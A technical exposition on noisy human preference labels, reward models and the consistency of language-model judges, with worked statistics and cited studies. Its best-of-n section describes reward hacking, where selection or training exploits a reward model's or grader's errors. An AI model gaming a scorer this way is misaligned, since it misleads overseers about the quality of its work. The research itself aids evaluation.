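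Errors in pairs from the same ranking tend to occur together. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so an annotator who misreads one answer can get up to eight pairs wrong. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts together and treated each as a separate data point, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

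### How often annotators agree

Early projects reported modest agreement, compared with the 50% expected if people chose at random between two responses. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

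Agreement also depends on the pair being compared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a human-written one. On comparisons they discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time.

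An agreement rate is not an accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two annotators each find it with probability a, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 73% then implies an accuracy of about 84%, and agreement of 63% implies about 75%. These estimates are too high if annotators share mistakes. Annotators who all favour the longer answer will agree even when it is worse.

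### Audits of the labels

Later audits looked for wrong labels directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's predictions confidently contradict it.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
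| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Flagged labels are hard to predict from the text, but they may still be correct. Errors from an annotator with a consistent bias can go unflagged because they are very predictable.

Other audits of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset from the Bai project, used different tests and got different results. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that it contradicted 25% of them. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) had three annotators check the facts in a sample of 50 items and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were inaccurate. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 55%. An inaccurate answer can also be the better of two bad ones, in which case the label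 is right but still teaches the model something false.

The *RLTHF* experiment then reversed the labels that its reward model contradicted. On HH-RLHF, this raised the trained language model's win rate against a version without preference training from 51.0% to 55.7%, which suggests that more of the reversed labels had been wrong than right. On TL;DR, a set of summaries where the reward model contradicted 20% of the labels, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%. A reward model can find mistakes in its own training data because it pools evidence from many similar pairs. The same method would also reverse labels from annotators with unusual but sincere tastes.

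### Mistakes and differences of taste

Counting wrong labels assumes that each comparison has a right one, but two careful people may disagree about which of two poems is better, or whether an answer is thorough or long-winded. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement *noise* when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and *signal* when it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience.

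Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish annotator error from real differences in preference. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone had independently been right 83% of the time, agreement would have risen to about 78%. But the figure would be the same if there were no right answers and, for every pair, 83% of people preferred the same summary.

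*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three annotators judge each item and improved the instructions over several pilot rounds. Unanimous agreement on whether answers were correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Tastes are unlikely to have changed between rounds, so part of the earlier disagreement was probably confusion about the task. But better instructions can also hide real differences in taste if they specify which qualities to reward.

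Another test compares annotators with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Such inconsistencies were common in both datasets it examined, PRISM and PluriHarms. Disagreement between annotators cannot explain them, though differences between the prompts might.

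People who judge the same pair often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. A majority vote turns each split into a single label and discards the minority view.

A *soft label* records how annotators split between two answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from several annotations per pair. If three of four people prefer answer A, the label is 0.75, and the loss is smallest when the reward model scores A 1.1 points above the other answer, the lead at which the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 75% chance of winning. With a majority label, the loss would keep falling as A's lead grew.

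Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. Some methods convert "significantly better" into 0.95 and "slightly better" into 0.75, but Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, argue that these numbers are arbitrary. Their method learns from the data how far ahead one answer must be for each phrase to apply. It predicts the strength of unseen preferences to within one level about 85% of the time.

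Some conflicting labels are errors, even on subjective questions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps cases where annotators agree on the better answer and differ only on whether the other is "normal" or "bad".

Audits are easier when each item has a right answer. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts relabelled benchmark items that ask whether one text is factually consistent with another, without seeing the original label or a model's prediction. They then discussed the items they disagreed on and reached agreement on nearly all of them. Of the labels changed in discussion, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, probably because contradictions are easy to miss. An expert can settle such a disagreement by pointing to the contradiction, which isn't possible when people disagree about which of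 two poems they prefer.

### Why training survives so many wrong labels

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, each with a right answer, and annotators are right 75% of the time. About 25,000 labels are then wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that every label is right is a decimal point followed by more than 12,000 zeros. Making a fully correct set more likely than not would take a majority vote among at least 67 equally accurate annotators on each pair, or 6.7 million judgements in all, even if their votes were independent.

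Preference data does not need to be fully correct to be useful for training. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on less than three quarters of pairs. Annotators still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time.

One reason is that random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and each label has a probability f of being flipped by accident. The label favours A if an annotator prefers A and no flip occurs, or prefers B and a flip does occur. The chance of this is

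p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = (1 − 2f)p + f

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the preference appears as 0.74. A is still ahead, as it is for any f below one half. At one half, every preference appears as 0.5 and the labels contain no information. Above one half, the order reverses.

Flipped labels make preferences look weaker. When a fraction f = 0.2 of labels are flipped, each preference's distance from an even split shrinks to 60% of its true size, so detecting a slight preference takes about 2.8 times as many labels. The flips also distort scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points but appears as 1.0 after the flips, and a 99% preference shrinks even more, from 4.6 points to 1.3. A reward model that ignores the flips can therefore rank answers well and still badly underestimate how much better the best ones are.

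Imprecise scores are often good enough to pick the best answer when its lead is large. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved an upper limit on the loss from choosing the answer with the highest estimated score. If the mean squared error of the scores falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by a factor of 10 in general. It falls by more if people rarely struggle to tell the best answer from the others, and by a factor of almost 1,000 when preferences are clearest.

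Researchers usually measure the harm from label noise by adding more noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of training pairs. The original labels already contain mistakes, so if 25% of them are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 30% of all labels, 40% end up wrong.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) added random flips to labels for a simulated four-legged robot. As the formula predicts, every preference-based method performed worse as the flip rate approached 50%. The paper also examined human labels for a simulated hand manipulating a pen, a task with a programmed measure of success. The labels contradicted that measure 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, so reversing every label would have matched the measure more often. The annotators may have been careless or judged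 something the measure left out.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested noise in a different kind of label, one that records which of two preferences is stronger. As the share of these labels flipped at random rose from 10% to 50%, the model's estimates of preference strength got worse. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer changed little, which is unsurprising because the ordinary preference labels were not flipped.

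### Correcting for a known flip rate

Someone who knows the flip rate can correct for it by replacing the ordinary loss with

[−(1 − f) log σ(d) + f log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2f)

The corrected loss subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label from the loss for the recorded label, then rescales the result. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss for the correct label. When no labels are flipped (f = 0), it is the ordinary loss. As f approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the correction magnifies chance fluctuations without limit.

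The corrected loss has a weakness. A model that memorises the recorded labels can reduce it indefinitely by increasing each lead. Another option is to build the flips into the predicted probability:

−log((1 − 2f)σ(d) + f)

When f is 0.2, this loss never exceeds 1.6, no matter how strongly a label contradicts the scores, so a single flipped label cannot change the scores much.

Both formulas require an estimate of f. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many datasets and models an annotator who either considers a pair carefully or tosses a coin. Someone who tosses a coin on 40% of pairs has a flip rate of 20%, because half of the tosses give the right answer. Comparing annotators with an expert is a poor way to detect this, since a careful annotator may also disagree with the expert. The paper therefore proposes checking annotators against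 their own earlier answers. On pairs where nearly everyone has the same preference, a careful annotator would almost always repeat their choice, while one who tosses a coin on 40% of pairs would do so only 68% of the time.

Companies can also hide test questions among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In their experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks. With 100 test questions, an estimated flip rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

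### Errors that depend on the answer

Annotators do not make mistakes at random, so the assumption above that every pair has the same chance of a flip does not hold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common patterns in their mistakes, including a tendency to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent answers that are wrong.

Suppose annotators err on 7% of ordinary pairs, but on 70% of pairs that set a fluent wrong answer against a plain right one. If 5% of all pairs are of this harder kind, the overall error rate is only about 10%. Yet on the harder pairs, the labels favour the wrong answer by 70 to 30, and collecting more of them only reinforces this error in the reward model. Taking a majority vote of three annotators would raise the error rate on these pairs from 70% to 78%.

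Pan and colleagues designed a training method for data in which the rate of labelling errors varies with the text. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts, and can exclude a set share of the labels from training if they match poorly. This can remove isolated mistakes, but it is less likely to remove a shared bias, because the bias makes the labels on similar answers wrong in the same direction.

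Checking the content of answers addresses the bias itself. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have code run before judging it. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the verified ones as examples, and reward models helped to filter the rest. Filtering left 26 million of the 40 million pairs. A reward model trained on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. Changes to the loss had brought no consistent gains among variants of an older model.

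### Choosing the best of many answers

Even rare errors can do great harm when someone uses a reward model's scores to select an answer. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a larger n makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but also makes it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's errors. Researchers call this exploitation *reward hacking*.

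If a reward model overrates 1% of bad answers, a set of 100 independent bad candidates contains at least one overrated answer 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Now suppose that 30% of candidates are good, and that an overrated answer outscores every good one. The reward model still prefers a good answer to a bad one 99% of the time. The chance that the selected answer is good is

0.993^n − 0.693^n

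The first term is the chance that no candidate is overrated, and the second removes the cases where no candidate is good either. The result rises from 30% with one candidate to 91% with about 11, then falls to 50% with 100 and 3% with 500.

The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on how they cluster. Suppose the model overrates every bad answer to 1% of prompts and no bad answers to the rest. It would still be 99% accurate on pairs of one good and one bad answer, but overrating could make it choose a bad answer on only 1% of prompts, however many candidates it compared.

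Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) measured the rise and fall with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems with known answers. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and used its prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual and its score unreliable. The table gives the percentage of correct selections.

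| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The penalty still helped, even though the network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

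The average scores of right and wrong answers do not show whether the highest-scoring of many answers will be right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of combinations, but in 71% wrong answers had a lower average and a wider spread. With few answers, the highest score usually comes from the group with the higher average, but with many it is more likely to come from the group with the wider spread.

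If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

One Skywork reward model scored right answers on GSM8K at 6.4 on average, with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers at 2.5, with a variance of 7.5. These figures put the crossover at about 125 answers, but this is only a rough estimate because the scores were not exactly normal and the figures combine many problems.

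That reward model's average accuracy across all problems still rose with n, from 33.5% at 32 answers to 39.5% at 8,192, but its accuracy on the problems where reward hacking occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Yano and colleagues propose estimating the crossover from the scores alone and stopping there. With a budget of 8,192 answers, this raised accuracy on the affected problems from 4.9% to 8.6%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and used 28% less computation.

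Training a language model against an imperfect score also favours answers that exploit the score's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI graders that marked medical and science answers against lists of criteria. One agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the other 92%. Training a model against the weaker grader raised that grader's scores sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. With the stronger grader, the two scores stayed close. The panel still rejected 15–28% of the stronger grader's new judgements that a criterion had been met, but this share did not grow during training. The stronger grader was much more expensive to run, which is partly why weaker ones remain common.

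## Language models as judges of pairs

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so many developers now use a *model judge*, a language model that grades or compares items in place of a person. Model judges rank chatbots and label training data, and researchers have tried them on more serious questions, such as which patient a hospital should see first. Often there is no answer key to check their judgements against. But when a judge compares pairs, some combinations of answers cannot all be right, and anyone can look for those without a key.

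### Counting cycles

A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one error, whatever the true order. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting such cycles to measure a judge's reliability.

The count requires only each item's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, one item beats the other two, while in a cycle each item wins once. An item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. If a judge compares every pair among n items, and item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of cycles is therefore

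T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The largest possible number, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The *coefficient of consistency* is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Thirty items form 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be cycles.

To see how many cycles an ordinary fallible judge produces, assume that the judge gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. Take three items whose true order is A, B, C. The cycle A over B, B over C and C over A requires a mistake only on A and C, which has a probability of e(1 − e)². The opposite cycle requires mistakes on both other pairs but not on A and C, which has a probability of e²(1 − e). The two add up to

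e(1 − e)

At 95% accuracy, 4.75% of triples are cyclic, which means about 193 cycles among 30 items and a ζ of 0.83. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces about 1,015 cycles and a ζ of 0.09.

Those 193 cycles come from only about 22 wrong answers among 435. A mistake about two items d places apart creates d − 1 cycles, one with each item between them, so reversing the first and last items creates 28 cycles and reversing two neighbours creates none.

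The cycle count also gives a minimum number of mistakes. Every cycle contains at least one mistake, and each comparison belongs to n − 2 triples, so T cycles require at least T/(n − 2) mistakes. For example, 193 cycles among 30 items require at least seven. In general, the proportion of comparisons that are wrong is at least a third of the proportion of triples that are cycles.

The cycle count puts no useful upper limit on the number of errors, because a judge with a consistent bias can make many errors without producing any cycles. A judge that always prefers the longer essay has a ζ of 1, even if length is unrelated to quality and so half its answers are wrong. A judge that always picks the essay it reads first produces cycles in a quarter of triples if the order within each pair is random, but none if the essays always appear in alphabetical order.

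*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured cycles for three models that compared long answers to questions, and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Each model matched the human choice only 68–69% of the time. If the other 31% were independent mistakes, about 21% of triples would be cycles (0.31 × 0.69). The measured rates are lower, even though the study raised them by leaving out triples in which one answer had already won both its comparisons, which cannot be cycles. Most of the disagreement with people must therefore come from something more consistent than random mistakes by the model, or from errors in the human labels. One consistent difference was length, as GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 59% of the cases where it disagreed with the human choice.

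### Ranking patients and homeless households

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on two tasks where a low rank can mean going without help. The first used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homeless services in St. Louis. For each pair of households, the model had to say which was more likely to need such services again within two years if helped now. The second used 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, and the model had to say which of two patients staff should see first.

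The judges were small open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The researchers ran them locally because the records were sensitive. In each group, a model compared a random 40% of all pairs, and a standard method turned the results into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process with a new random sample of pairs.

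They measured consistency within a run by ζ, using only triples in which the model had compared all three pairs. With 40% of pairs compared, about one triple in 16 (0.4³) meets this condition, which still leaves more than 350,000 triples among the single adults. They measured agreement between the two rankings by Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

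A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it followed a new random order in each run, it would produce no cycles, but its rankings would be unrelated. Its rankings would agree perfectly, despite the cycles, if it gave the same contradictory answers every time.

| Group | Measure | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | Consistency within a run | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 |
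| Young people | Agreement between runs | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Families | Consistency within a run | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| Families | Agreement between runs | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | Consistency within a run | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 |
| Emergency patients | Agreement between runs | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

Llama was the most consistent within a run in every group, and Qwen had the highest agreement between runs in every group. However, the differences in agreement between runs are far too small to rank the models for emergency patients, or to rank Qwen above Llama for young people. The contrast between the two models is clearest for families, where Qwen's two rankings put 3.5% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with 6% for Llama, although Qwen produced more cycles.

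In these large groups, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the cycle rate, so about 5% of Qwen's triples of families were cycles. The share of its comparisons that were wrong must be at least a third of that, or about 1.7%. If Qwen had compared all 243,253 pairs of families with the same cycle rate, it would have made more than 4,000 mistakes, whatever the true order. Pokharel and colleagues point out that where comparisons contradict each other, someone's place in the ranking depends on how the method happens to resolve the contradiction.

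They also took random subsets of the people in each group and found about the same cycle rate at every subset size. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry simulation in which neighbouring items are always the same distance apart. In that simulation, doubling the number of items multiplies the number of triples by about eight but only roughly doubles the number of cycles, because nearly all cycles involve items close together. The cycle rate therefore falls towards zero as the list grows. They conclude that the language models' mistakes do not depend on the distance between items in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

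The steady rate does not support that conclusion. Every triple is equally likely to appear in a random subset, so the expected cycle rate is the same at every size, whatever produced the comparisons. Subsets of data simulated from the Bradley–Terry model would show the same steadiness. The simulated lists also grow differently, because each new item extends the range of scores, whereas new patients mostly fall between those already on the list. The steady rate does mean that a pilot with 30 people, which takes only 435 comparisons, gives a fair estimate of the cycle rate among hundreds.

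Agreement between runs rises with the size of the group. When a model compares 40% of pairs, each person appears in about 12 comparisons in a group of 30 and about 200 in a group of 500, so the larger ranking is steadier even though the model is no better at judging. In the simulation, with ζ fixed at 0.5, agreement rose from about 0.55 for 20 items to 0.79 for 100.

Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend using both measures. They advise collecting more comparisons if ζ is high and agreement is low, but say that more data will not fix the problem if ζ is low. This is right when the model repeats the same mistakes, but when the mistakes are independent, extra comparisons average them out, as they did in the simulation.

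Neither measure shows whether the right patient came first. The hospital's nurses had given every patient an urgency level, but the study did not compare the rankings with those levels. A hospital considering such a judge would need that comparison more than either measure, because a judge that consistently underrated one kind of emergency could score perfectly on both.

### Rankings that depend on the opponent

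Some leaderboards don't compare every pair of models. AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots, uses a model judge to compare each chatbot's answers only with those of a fixed baseline model, and ranks the chatbots by how often the judge prefers their answers. This saves work, but it assumes that a chatbot's lead over one opponent predicts its lead over others.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by ranking 20 chatbots 20 times, each time with a different one as the baseline. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings. An average of 61% kept the same place between any two rankings. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced.

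On single questions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles in 4.0% of cases when the three chatbots were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles in 21–23% of cases regardless of the gap, not much better than tossing a coin. It was mostly responding to the order of the two answers, and swapping them reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of the questions.

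When Xu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of questions, the outright cycles among the 20 chatbots disappeared, but a single score per chatbot still could not explain the overall win rates. GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. With a single score per chatbot, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Gaps of this size are enough to reorder closely ranked chatbots when the baseline changes.

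Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced cycles by 17–44% for GPT-4-Turbo compared with choosing the order at random, but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles. Allowing it to declare a tie increased both position bias and cycles.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. Compared with the length-adjusted AlpacaEval ranking, a tournament with the same adjustment raised Kendall's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Taking the human ranking as correct, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length adjustment, which corrects one consistent bias, made a much larger difference,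 cutting the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the AlpacaEval ranking from 35 to 17.

A round robin also requires many comparisons, because it pairs each new chatbot with every one already in the table. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by choosing each opponent according to the results so far, much as a binary search narrows down a position. In a table of 20, a new chatbot then has five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings match the human one almost as well as those from a full round robin.

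### One order or several

When a judge's inconsistency is random scatter around one order, more comparisons will reveal that order. But a judge could also produce cycles by switching between several orders, each internally consistent. Suppose it ranks the items A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. More comparisons would not produce a single correct ranking, because the judge has no single underlying order.

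Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models are often like this. They had seven open models compare pairs of items within four sets of 50: jokes by how funny they were, people by which one a runaway car should sacrifice, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared many times, in four wordings and both orders.

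They tested the rule that Ren and colleagues assumed in their limit on sorting: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The rule holds whenever each item has one score and random noise of the same kind affects every comparison. In nearly every case, the models broke the rule by more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the answers stayed fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

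A judge's choices can break this rule and still fit a single ranking. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 70%, then the order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. But these percentages don't fit a single scale of scores, because on such a scale A should beat C at least 90% of the time. A judge could have one order and still make more mistakes on some pairs than the distance between the items would suggest.

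Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. On each comparison, the judge uses set k with probability πₖ. It tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(s_Aₖ − s_Bₖ)]

To check for overfitting, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. Several sets of scores usually predicted the hidden results at least as well as one set did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, one set of scores was enough.

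Where the fit found several orders, the differences sometimes seemed to reflect confusion about a single item rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, 41st out of 50 in its main order but third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its comparisons. The human answers to the moral dilemmas also split. In 59% of judgements, people spared children and pregnant women, while in another 26% they spared doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B had a single order on this task, and it resembled the human majority's.

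A test on moral principles found more support for a single ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) presented five models with pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. The seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, each presented in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated trials.

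- In 36 of the 60 sets, one order of the principles agreed with the more probable answer on every pair.
- In 8 of the 60, one order did so with at least 90% probability on every pair. Six of these sets came from GPT-5.2.
- In 13 of the 60, some mixture of orders could have produced the probabilities.

If the models had favoured one side of each pair at random, a single order would have fitted about one set in 400, so 36 in 60 is strong evidence of structure. The mixture test fails when the answers are too decisive on some pairs and not on others. For instance, if a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, every order in the mixture must put A above C, so the judge can't prefer C to A half the time. Any judge that fitted the formula of Chawla and colleagues exactly would pass this test, because a Bradley–Terry judge is equivalent to one that draws an order at random for each comparison. The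 47 sets that failed are therefore evidence against that formula too, at least for these models and questions, although the test is so strict that a small deviation can cause a failure.

But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of descriptions, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one presentation order and second from last in the other.

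Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets, which hid this instability. Four of the five models then appeared to have a clear and very similar moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Pooling may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Chawla and colleagues found several rankings in data that combined four wordings and both orders of presentation. A judge that followed one ranking for each form of the question would appear to have several in the pooled data.

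All five models answered the moral questions without reasoning first, so models that deliberate may behave differently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on prices. Each model read a short description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. For some questions, it estimated the most that this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. For others, it saw two priced offers and estimated how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

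The answers should be consistent with each other. For example, if a person would pay up to $500 for a flight that costs $400, and up to $450 for one that costs $300, the second flight is the better deal by $50, and its price could rise by $50 before the two were equally attractive. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for a set of dollar values that would fit the average answers. They found none for any of the six models. The best-fitting values typically missed by 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19–45% for hotels.

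This is a harder test than putting items in order, because the amounts must agree as well as the ranking. The preferred offer reversed less often. Asking about the two items separately instead of together clearly changed which offer came out ahead in one to six of the 48 comparisons, with GPT-5.5 at one and Claude Opus 4.8 at six. When the researchers asked only about two offers at a time and compared the direct answer with a chain of smaller steps, the preferred offer reversed in at most 4 of 96 cases. The models' preferences were therefore more consistent within one form of question than across two. Repeating the questions would not remove the discrepancy between the two forms, because it was present in the averages.

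### Why more judges help less than their number suggests

A majority vote among several models works well against one model's repeated mistakes when the models err independently. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some of this overlap must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead judges that have nothing else in common. But models from the same company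 shared more errors, as did models built on the same design. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when different companies made them, so choosing the most accurate judges for a panel may make it less diverse.

Shared errors also distort the scores that a model judge gives. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model is right on 60% of all questions, but on only a tenth of those the judge gets wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The judge scores the weaker model at 69% instead of 60%, because the model gains about 11 points for shared mistakes and loses only 2 for correct answers that the judge marks wrong. A model that is better than the judge can lose more points than it gains. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the leaderboard data,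 where judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

A majority vote among models can gain little when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. If the models had erred independently at their average accuracy of 75%, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

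The models tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Three or fewer were right on 27 questions, which would practically never happen with independent errors. Correlation made it more common for every judge to be right but less common for the majority to be right, just as clustering errors within a set makes a perfect set more likely but a mostly correct one less likely.

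Voting could not have helped with some of the hardest questions, which were unfair. A few depended on documents that the models had not seen or on recent court rulings, and one contained a misprint. Someone without an answer key would also not know which model was best, so the best single model is not quite the right comparison for them. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone did not show which one.

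Shared errors limit a vote among judges just as persistent errors limit repeated votes by one judge. If each judge errs on 10% of pairs, and all the judges share half of these errors, 5% of pairs stay wrong however many judges vote. Voting then halves the error rate at best, which may be enough for a user who needs most pairs to be right. But with 20 items, and so 190 pairs, an average of more than nine answers would still be wrong. If the shared errors fall on pairs at random, the chance that all 190 are right is about 1 in 17,000.

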